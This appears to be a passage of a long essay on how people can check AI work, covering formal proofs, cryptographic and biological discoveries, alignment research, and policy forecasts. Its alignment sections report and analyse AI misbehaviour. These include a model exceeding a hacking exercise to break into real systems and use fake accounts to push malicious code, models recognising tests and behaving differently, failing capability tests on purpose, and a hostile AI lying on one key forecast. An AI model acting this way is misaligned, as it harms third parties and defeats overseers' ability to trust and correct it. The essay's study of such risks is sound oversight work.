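An AI often proves things about a copy of the program, rewritten in a language that suits the proof assistant, and the copy may not behave like the original. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps several computers in agreement. Claude's answer closely resembled a published description of the general method. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. Formal models written by leading AIs scored near 100% on following the rules of the language but about 46% on matching the real program.

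Bugs found this way can be real even if the formal copy of the program is inaccurate. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalise one of the company's programs and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. A developer can confirm a suspected bug by reproducing it in the original program, so an inaccurate copy only wastes some time. The copy's accuracy matters much more when the proof succeeds and no bug turns up.

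One remedy is to run the copy and the original on the same inputs. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) did this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the right behaviour is whatever CPython does. Claude Opus 5.5 copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and each copy had to match the original on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. A second AI agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

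A translation that matches the original code on tens of thousands of inputs may still differ on inputs nobody tested. Tolmach and Klaus prefer an ordinary program that translates the code by fixed rules, because fixing one faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. Someone can also prove that the rules preserve the code's meaning. Proofs about the compiled code don't need a translated copy, but they still need an accurate description of the processor.

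### Which requirements someone can write down

Some requirements are easy to specify because they are the same for almost every program, such as that the program must never crash or read memory it shouldn't. Others are easy to specify because they compare the program with itself. For example, restoring a compressed file should give back the original, and a new version should give the same answers as the old one. A verifier can reasonably ask an AI to prove that a program meets these requirements, or can at least fuzz the program heavily.

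Other requirements take work to specify. Suppose a hospital wants nurses to see only the records of patients on their own ward. The specification has to cover a patient who moved wards this morning, a nurse filling in for a colleague, an emergency in which nobody has time to ask permission, and a nurse who is a patient on the ward and wants to read her own record. Once the hospital has decided these cases, an AI can try to prove that no sequence of requests reveals a record against the rules. Tolmach and Klaus give a more technical example, a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anything can be proved about it, someone has to decide what happens if memory runs out and which operations other parts of the program can interrupt.

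Nobody has written a specification for good design, or for what a user meant by a vague request. Code can meet every stated requirement and still be so tangled that the next change takes a month. Sumner dealt with this by keeping the Rust code close to the Zig code, so people who knew the old version could understand the new one. This is possible only when people already understand an old version.

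The verifier can still limit how much depends on these judgements. If the compression programs run in a sandbox with no network access, they can't send anyone's files elsewhere, whatever their code contains. The verifier must then trust the sandbox, but one sandbox can serve thousands of programs. If a request is vague, the customer can try an early version and say what is wrong with it. Someone still has to write down any requirement the customer can't check by using the program, such as the access rules.

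## Checking scientific and alignment research

A research report usually makes several claims that need different checks. Suppose an AI tests 40 batteries, half of them with a new additive, and reports that the additive makes batteries last longer. It sends the data, the analysis code, an explanation of how the additive works and a prediction that the additive will change the car industry.

| Part of the result | In the battery report | How to check it |
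|---|---|---|
| Something to run or measure | The analysis program gives the reported figures | Run it on the raw data |
| An experiment | Batteries with the additive lasted 20% longer | Build new batteries and repeat the test |
| A statistical inference | The difference isn't due to chance | Ask for every comparison the AI tried, then test the stated one on data it hasn't seen |
| A conceptual argument | The additive works by protecting one electrode | Find a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong, and test that |
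| A judgement of importance | Carmakers will want this | Ask several carmakers, or wait |

The first check takes minutes and the second may take months. The statistical check matters more for an AI than for a person, because an AI can try many comparisons in an afternoon. If it measures 20 unrelated things that the additive doesn't affect, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The verifier can hold back the data from half the batteries and test a single stated claim on that data, which brings the chance of a false positive back to 5%.

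Repeating an experiment is an imperfect way to check a claim. Suppose it confirms 80% of true effects and 5% of false ones. If half of the AI's claims are true, a confirmed claim is right 94% of the time. If only one in ten is true, that falls to 64%, and a second independent confirmation raises it to 97%.

### An attack that anyone can run

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let people confirm who sent a message. The signer has a secret key, and everyone else checks signatures with a matching public key. HAWK's designers wanted it to be secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to work out the secret key. The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and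 the researcher who worked with it wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

An outsider can test the attack without following the mathematics. They generate a pair of keys, give only the public key to Anthropic's code, and check whether it recovers the secret key. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected running time is three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores (The Hacker News, 2026).

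A successful run of the attack shows that HAWK-256 can be broken. According to Anthropic, this takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of the expected 2⁶⁴, or 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain far too hard to attack, so the estimate of how much weaker they are rests on an argument that nobody can confirm by experiment. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and Mythos found a symmetry in it that nobody had exploited. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one efficiently. The symmetry is a kind of certificate, since a computer can confirm by multiplying matrices that it maps the grid onto itself and preserves every distance. An expert still has to check the estimate of how long the attack would take on a larger key.

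Ivezic reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. They had more than a day to examine the attack, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June. Leiden University also accepts the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake, so their withdrawal is good evidence that the parts of the attack nobody can run are correct.

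Anthropic published a second attack on the same day, against a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Full AES with a 128-bit key scrambles a message in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. It needs the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take over a trillion years to collect at a trillion per second. Anthropic claims only that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, which was also impossible to carry out.

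Claude found this attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They weren't cryptographers, so specialists might have been quicker. They could test some parts by computer. For example, the earlier attack had to try 256 values of a guess, while Claude's method calculates a fingerprint that should be the same for all 256. A program can check whether the fingerprints match on random cases. But the fingerprint takes extra work to calculate, so somebody has to count the steps to see how much the attack saves overall. The range of 200 to 800 comes from different ways of measuring the running time.

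When a result needs too much computation to run, the verifier can ask for a smaller one that can be run. Anthropic is much more confident about a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, because anyone can pick a random key and check that the attack recovers it. The company was still working out how many messages the attack needs and why some keys are harder to recover.

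### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anyone can look up the sequences to confirm that the genes exist and use standard software to measure how closely they resemble known ones, but in early October nobody knew what the enzymes did.

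Testing whether the enzymes defend bacteria against viruses takes laboratory work. A team could put the enzymes' genes into bacteria, expose the bacteria to viruses and see whether more of them survive. A negative result would rule out very little, because the enzymes might still defend against other viruses or do something unrelated to defence. Somebody also has to guess what the enzymes do before designing a test, whereas the HAWK attack came with a test that settled the main question in an afternoon.

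It is also hard to check whether a discovery like this is new and whether the AI made it without much human direction. A literature search can't rule out an earlier unpublished result. The sequences don't show who chose where to look, so outsiders would need the company's records to find out. Neither question affects whether the enzymes exist or what they do.

### Where checking holds research up

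When AI produces results faster than people can check them, checking limits the pace of research. Over several months, Anthropic's cryptography researchers spent the vast majority of their time checking Claude's results. Anthropic predicts that academic cryptographers will soon have the same problem, because they will have to judge whether each AI result is correct, new and useful.

Handing a task to an AI saves time only if checking the answer is quick enough, and the more often the AI fails, the quicker the check must be. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and a check always reveals whether the AI succeeded. If the AI succeeds half the time, the check must take less than 90 minutes for handing over the task to save time. The limit is two hours and 24 minutes at a success rate of 80% and 45 minutes at 25%.

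AI systems can do part of this work. A second model can rerun a paper's analysis, look for errors in its code or try to repeat a computer experiment, and a person can often confirm a fault it reports. The model's opinion of whether an idea will work is less reliable. When several copies of Mythos were working on HAWK, one dismissed the key idea as infeasible and another later made it work, so a reviewer that relied on the first copy's opinion would have missed the discovery.

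### Whether people can judge alignment research

Leike hopes to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then have it work out how to align more powerful systems. The plan depends on people being able to tell whether the AI's research is any good.

Some alignment research is easy to judge. If an AI claims to have improved a monitor that catches sabotage, its developers can measure how many attempts the new monitor catches. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, with the big advantage that researchers can copy a model, change any part of it and rerun it thousands of times.

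Conceptual work is harder to judge. It includes descriptions of how an AI might cause harm, research agendas, and arguments that a planned system will be safe. No experiment or proof can yet settle whether such work is right, so people have to judge it by thinking and arguing. Philosophers have often done this for centuries without agreeing. Work can stop being conceptual when it becomes testable, as Einstein's theory of relativity did when it made predictions about the orbit of Mercury.

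This suggests automating the testable research first and using its results to judge the rest. For example, if an AI argues that a certain method would expose hidden goals, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and try the method on it. The most important claim, that the next system will be safe, is harder to test because switching the system on could be dangerous. Engineers face the same problem with a new nuclear reactor, and they solve it with a detailed understanding built up from earlier tests. AI researchers don't yet understand their models that well, and a model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

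When Leike proposed his plan, other researchers disagreed about how easily people could judge the AI's proposals. Some argued that if people can't recognise a good proposal from an AI, they can't recognise one from a colleague either, so the field would be in trouble with or without AI. Others replied that a colleague's proposal may contain honest mistakes but rarely contains flaws designed to escape notice, which an AI trained to impress reviewers might produce.

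The sceptics also argued that most convincing proposals might not work. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would convince a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. An AI that picks a convincing proposal at random would then almost never pick a working one. A reviewer who spends years on each proposal would reject more of the bad ones, but the remaining bad ones could still vastly outnumber the good ones.

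The main reply was that the counting argument proves too much. It applies equally to a person who sets out to write something convincing, and it implies that better reviewing makes no difference until reviewing is almost perfect. The defenders preferred to imagine hiring a talented contractor with no scruples. Cheating is easier than doing the job when the review is short, but doing the job properly soon becomes the easier way to get paid when well-informed critics have weeks to look for flaws. The numbers in the counting argument are invented, so it shows that a flawed proposal could pass but not how often one would.

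Both sides appealed to cryptography. The sceptics said that people had put far more effort into learning to recognise a good cipher than into designing AES, and that even now nobody can prove AES secure. The defenders said that it is still easier to recognise a good cipher, or a good attack, than to invent one. HAWK supports part of each argument. Experts missed its weakness for two years, but once somebody had produced the attack, an outsider could confirm it in an afternoon. A claim that an alignment method works is usually like the claim that HAWK was secure, which was harder to check than the claim that it was broken.

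Leike relies only on the claim that people with AI assistance can find flaws they would miss alone. He didn't expect unaided people to reliably tell good proposals from bad ones. Assisted reviewers would have to avoid accepting bad proposals, but they could reject many good ones because the AI can always write more. They would still need to limit the number of attempts, as with any imperfect checker.

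### Why "this model is aligned" is so hard to check

Roughly speaking, a model is aligned if it does what people intend and has no hidden aims that conflict with that. This has to hold in every situation, including ones nobody has met yet, so we would have to wait to check part of the claim. Part of the claim is also unstated, because people haven't settled what they intend in every situation.

Testing gives a limited guarantee. If a model shows no serious misbehaviour in 10,000 random test runs, the verifier can be 95% confident that it seriously misbehaves in fewer than about three in 10,000 runs of that kind. This figure doesn't cover situations that the tests left out, such as the model receiving control of a company's servers. It also assumes that the model treats a test like any other task. A model that can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, could pass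 all 10,000 and behave differently afterwards. A misaligned model would have a reason to do this.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found clear misbehaviour when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. People can confirm such findings by reading the record of the run.

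Good behaviour was harder to interpret. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models realised they were being tested. The results would look equally clean either way, so more tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. A test that the model can't distinguish from real use could show this, but such tests get harder to build as models get better at recognising them.

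Even confirming that a model did nothing wrong in the past takes a lot of work. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap only while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found no other incident as serious.

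A person would need about 77 working years to read those 9.2 million records at a minute each, so using a model was the only practical choice. But the reviewing model came from the same family as the models under investigation and may share their blind spots. The first scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so it would miss harmful behavior that didn't involve it, such as deliberately writing poor code.

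### What outside checkers could confirm

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) splits its argument about misalignment into eight claims, so a critic can accept some and reject others. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and others concern the safeguards that would limit the harm from such unnoticed misalignment. The report also lists its own weak points, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

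Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusions, but they couldn't confirm that the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

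Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples in the internal version also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than it did in the public version, so someone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic.

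It is easier to check that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe than to check that it is aligned, because the verifier can set difficult tasks and watch the model fail. A model could fail on purpose, which is why Anthropic needed its claim about hidden abilities. A developer who relies on these tests also has to repeat them for each new model, and as models improve, one will eventually pass and the tests will no longer reassure the developer.

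In an earlier review, from March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use avoids some of the problems with tests, but it isn't available before release, and it is weak evidence about a model that is waiting for a rare opportunity.

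A checker with more access can't always share more evidence with everyone else. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had far greater access than Jurkovic and colleagues had, but the study states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which findings depended on the missing material. Readers have to trust METR, just as someone who sees only the transcript of an interactive proof has to trust the verifier who took part.

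### Accepting research from an AI

Suppose an AI gives its developers a new lie detector for language models, along with a report on 60 experiments. They could decide what to accept as follows:

1. **Separate the claims.** The report might claim that the detector catches 90% of lies in a standard test, that it works on other models, that it does so by reading a particular signal inside the model, and that it can replace human monitoring.
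2. **Check the cheap claims in full.** The developers write new examples that the AI hasn't seen and run the detector on them. They also rerun all the analysis code on the raw data.
3. **Sample the expensive ones.** The AI first submits the results of all 60 experiments, including any that failed, so that it can't change them later. The developers repeat every experiment that the conclusion can't do without, and a random selection of the others.
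4. **Attack the argument.** People and a different model look for flaws in the explanation. The developers plant some known flaws in a copy of the report to see how many the critics find.
5. **Write down what rests on trust.** This includes every experiment nobody repeated and every situation nobody tested.

Like other spot checks, the random selection in the third step can easily miss rare fabrications. If the AI made up six of the 60 results, repeating 25 at random would miss all six only about 3% of the time, but if it made up just one, the developers would miss it 58% of the time. So they should always repeat any result that the conclusion depends on.

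For the lie detector, the last step would produce a list of three open questions. The developers can build models that lie on command, but they don't know whether a model with its own reasons to lie would show the same signal. They also don't know whether the detector would still work on a model that had learned about it in training, or whether the AI that designed it left a gap it could exploit. They could reasonably install the detector as an extra alarm, because the main danger would then be a false sense of security, but the evidence wouldn't justify removing the human monitors.

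## Checking policy advice and forecasts

Suppose a government wants to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from cars, which are now 100 million tonnes a year. An AI advises it to raise the fuel tax by 30 cents a litre and predicts that this will cut these emissions by 10% within five years at the lowest possible cost. Officials can check some parts of this advice in an afternoon, but nobody can check it as a whole.

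| Part of the advice | Example | How to check it | When, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited fact | Cars emit 100 million tonnes a year | Look up the source | Now, in minutes |
| Calculation | If fuel use falls 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, a 20% rise cuts it by 10% | Redo it | Now, in seconds |
| Causal claim | Drivers really do respond that strongly | Study places that raised their tax, or run a trial | Weeks with existing data, years without |
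| Forecast | Emissions will be 90 million tonnes or less in five years | Wait | In five years, for almost nothing |
| Claim that no option is better | Nothing else saves 10 million tonnes for less | Compare a fixed list of options, and look for others | Now, in days or weeks, but only for options someone thinks of |
| Weighing of values | The saving justifies the cost to drivers | No check exists | Someone has to decide |

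If the AI cites 30 facts, a person who spends five minutes on each can check them all in two and a half hours. This doesn't show that the AI chose them fairly, because it could cite 30 accurate studies and omit the one that found no effect. A correct calculation can also mislead if it relies on a wrong assumption. If drivers cut their fuel use by only 0.2% for each 1% rise in price, the same arithmetic gives a cut of 4% for a 20% price rise.

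### Why no certificate covers the whole recommendation

A certificate lets a verifier confirm, using information it already has, that an answer meets a precise condition. The classes P, NP and PSPACE contain only precise questions, and the government's question isn't precise yet. It combines all four kinds of acceptance condition, including one that nobody has stated.

Part of the missing information will never exist, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the tax increase. Suppose the government raises the tax and emissions fall to 88 million tonnes in five years. If they would have fallen to 92 million anyway because people were buying electric cars, the increase accounts for only 4 million tonnes of the drop. Economists can estimate the 92 million figure from a similar country that didn't change its tax, but they have to assume that emissions in the two countries would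 otherwise have changed in the same way.

The government can make part of its question precise by listing options and their estimated costs. Suppose the tax costs $40 for each tonne it saves, and subsidies for electric cars cost $70. Every tonne costs at least $40, so no mix of the two can save 10 million tonnes for less than $400 million. This proof is complete, but it covers only those two options and depends on both estimates. If a third option cost $25 a tonne, the tax would not be the cheapest.

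"Lowest cost" also depends on how much weight we give to different people's costs. Suppose poorer households would pay $200 million of the $400 million that the tax costs, but only $50 million of the $700 million that the subsidies cost. If a dollar lost by a poorer household counts the same as any other, the tax is better. If it counts more than three times as much, the subsidies are better. An official can check this arithmetic in a minute, but nobody can find the right weight through research. So it is reasonable to ask an AI which value judgements would reverse its advice, and to leave those judgements to people who answer to voters.

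### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A government might ask for two forecasts, one if it raises a tax and one if it doesn't, and treat the difference as the effect of the increase. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains why this can fail. A forecast might correctly give a higher chance of a bad economy next year if the opposition wins this year's election, but this may be because the opposition is more likely to win when the economy is already bad.

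The same thing can happen with the tax, even if the forecasts are perfect. Suppose a green party and its rival are equally likely to win the next election. There is an 80% chance that the green party would raise the tax if it won, and a 20% chance that its rival would. Whether or not the tax rises, the chance of a 10% cut in emissions is 70% under the green party, which would also build railways, and 30% under its rival. The correct forecasts are still a 62% chance of the cut if the tax rises and 38% if it doesn't, because a tax rise is a sign that the green party won.

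Separate forecasts for each party would reveal this, since the chance of the cut under either party is the same with or without the tax. But many other factors could affect both the decision and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people to forecast but not for an AI. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, although no study has measured how well it works.

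No real event can settle whether such a causal forecast was right. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, is therefore using a strategy game called Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game and change one decision, so they can see the outcome of every option. Success in the game would be only indirect evidence about real taxes. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts there thought the systems still trailed the best people.

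### Scoring forecasts after the event

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, the standard way to grade it is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
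|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes the tax this year | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Fuel sales fall in the first year | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The oil price doubles | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The average is 0.31, so one confident mistake has made this forecaster look worse than someone who said 50% every time. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

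A forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions. Alexander's earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

They also have to answer a lot of them. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 80%, so their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22. The overconfident forecaster does better by 0.05 whenever the event happens and worse by 0.15 whenever it doesn't. These swings are much larger than the average difference of 0.01. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions has to be about

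7.85 × (standard deviation of the difference ÷ average difference)².

The standard deviation is about 0.092, so telling the two forecasters apart takes roughly 660 questions. With only 100, the worse forecaster would still get the better score about 11% of the time. If the overconfident forecaster said 75% instead of 80%, it would take about 2,600 questions. The questions also have to be independent, but a single recession could decide dozens of economic forecasts at once.

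### How AI forecasters compare with people

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the latest round, which is a statistical tie. On a yes-or-no question, that gap is like assigning a probability of 70.2% instead of 70% to the actual outcome. Their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A 20-point lead is like assigning 70% instead of 57%.

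Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places late in that contest. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

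The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion in July from the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, says AI hasn't matched them in its client work, although it concedes the sample is small. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also makes the good point that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude.

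### Why a good record may not carry over

Tournament questions usually resolve within months, but the government's forecast can't be scored for five years, by which time the AI that made it will probably be obsolete. A forecaster can also do well over three months by assuming that most things will stay the same, but that assumption is worse over 20 years.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to check even when they resolve quickly. Suppose each of 100 possible disasters has a 1% chance of happening this year, and a careless forecaster says 0.1% for each. If the disasters are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case the careless forecaster gets a better Brier score than one who correctly said 1%.

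A forecaster's good general record may not carry over to an unusual subject either. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, meaning one of seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single miss proves little. But Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts doubt that there is a special problem with forecasting it.

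A hostile AI could also earn a good record on thousands of questions, then lie about the one decision it wanted to influence.

### Checking whether forecasts agree with one another

A verifier can test some forecasts before the event by asking related questions, much as a program checker does. Suppose an AI gives these probabilities:

- The government has a 60% chance of raising the tax.
- If it does, emissions have a 50% chance of falling by 10%.
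- If it doesn't, they have a 20% chance of falling by 10%.

The overall chance of a 10% fall must then be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. If the AI answers 55% when asked directly, at least one of its four answers is wrong, although this check can't identify which one.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested AI systems on ten rules of this kind. It measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it. For example, if an AI gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, and will bet at those odds, someone could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one for each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Small violations are normal, because a model may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next, so the test allowed some tolerance.

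More consistent systems tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including one about conditional probabilities, but consistency on other rules was a poor predictor of the scores. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a system's forecasts to make them consistent, the forecasts didn't become more accurate, or even more consistent on rules they hadn't adjusted for.

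Those models are now old. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two consistency measures, which check whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up properly and whether any outcome gets a higher probability than something it implies. Both measures compare outcomes of the same event, which are probably easier to keep consistent than separate answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasting systems still commonly break basic rules when they receive each question separately. For instance, they may give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

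A verifier should ask related questions in separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests models both in separate conversations and within a single one, and treats consistency within a single conversation as the weaker test.

When the answers conflict, it helps to look at the reasons behind them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gave a model the reasoning behind each conflicting forecast and had it reconcile the forecasts, which improved consistency and accuracy. The reasoning may show, for example, that one forecast overlooked a recent poll, which a reader couldn't tell from the numbers alone.

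Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In the tax example, an AI could change the chance of success with the tax from 50% to 90% and the overall chance from 38% to 62%. The new forecasts would be just as consistent as the old ones, but they would make the tax look far more effective. The linearity test has the same weakness, but its verifier has one known correct value to compare with, which is not available for a forecast about a new tax.

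Developers can also train models to be more consistent, as in several studies cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). This may make the forecasts more useful, but training a model to pass any check makes passing it weaker evidence that the model's answers are good.

### When the last check is a person

After these checks, an official still has to decide whether the causal argument is convincing and whether the costs are worth it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that judgement. In the study, AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on British policy issues in text conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

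AI moved opinions by about 13 percentage points, while the debaters moved them by about 8. It also did better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money to charity. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

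This is strong evidence that an official who is convinced by an AI has learned little about whether it is right, but weaker evidence about what officials can do with time and help. The participants were paid volunteers who had no particular reason to check anything, while a finance ministry can look up every claim. At five minutes per claim, checking 37 claims takes about three hours and checking 12 takes one. An official can therefore limit the AI to a short written case and have someone check every claim before the official reads it. The AI may still be as persuasive as a champion debater under that limit, but it will make fewer claims to check.

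When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Waiting before making a decision might therefore help, although people may forget the accurate claims along with the false ones.

### Whether people judge advice better than they devise it

Some people are more optimistic about human judgement because recognising a good outcome is much easier than bringing one about. Voters notice when rents rise or trains stop running, though few could design a housing policy or a timetable. Criticism is also easier than design, since a critic needs to find only one serious flaw. An official who could not have devised a fuel tax might still see that it would ruin rural bus companies. A second AI that argues the other side can also help people find flaws, though not reliably.

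The optimists are probably right about outcomes that people can already see, but the government has to judge whether this tax will lead to the outcome it wants. People can agree that cleaner air and cheap transport would be good without knowing whether the tax would bring them about. Even afterwards, voters may credit the tax for a fall in emissions that electric cars would have caused anyway. And if critics find no flaw in a plan, they may have missed one.

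An experiment could help decide between the two views. It needs policy problems where the researchers know the result of every option but the officials don't. Replays of a game like Freeciv could provide them. The AI would argue for the best option in half the cases and for a bad one in the rest. Officials would have several days, the power to check sources and an AI critic. If they accepted 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, about 95 cases of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

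The researchers would also need a group of officials who chose without AI. If the advised officials rejected most of the bad advice and made better choices overall than this group, that would support the optimists. If they accepted bad advice nearly as often as good, or did worse than the officials working alone, that would support the sceptics. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with more persuasive models, because officials who can resist bad advice from current models may not resist it from later ones.
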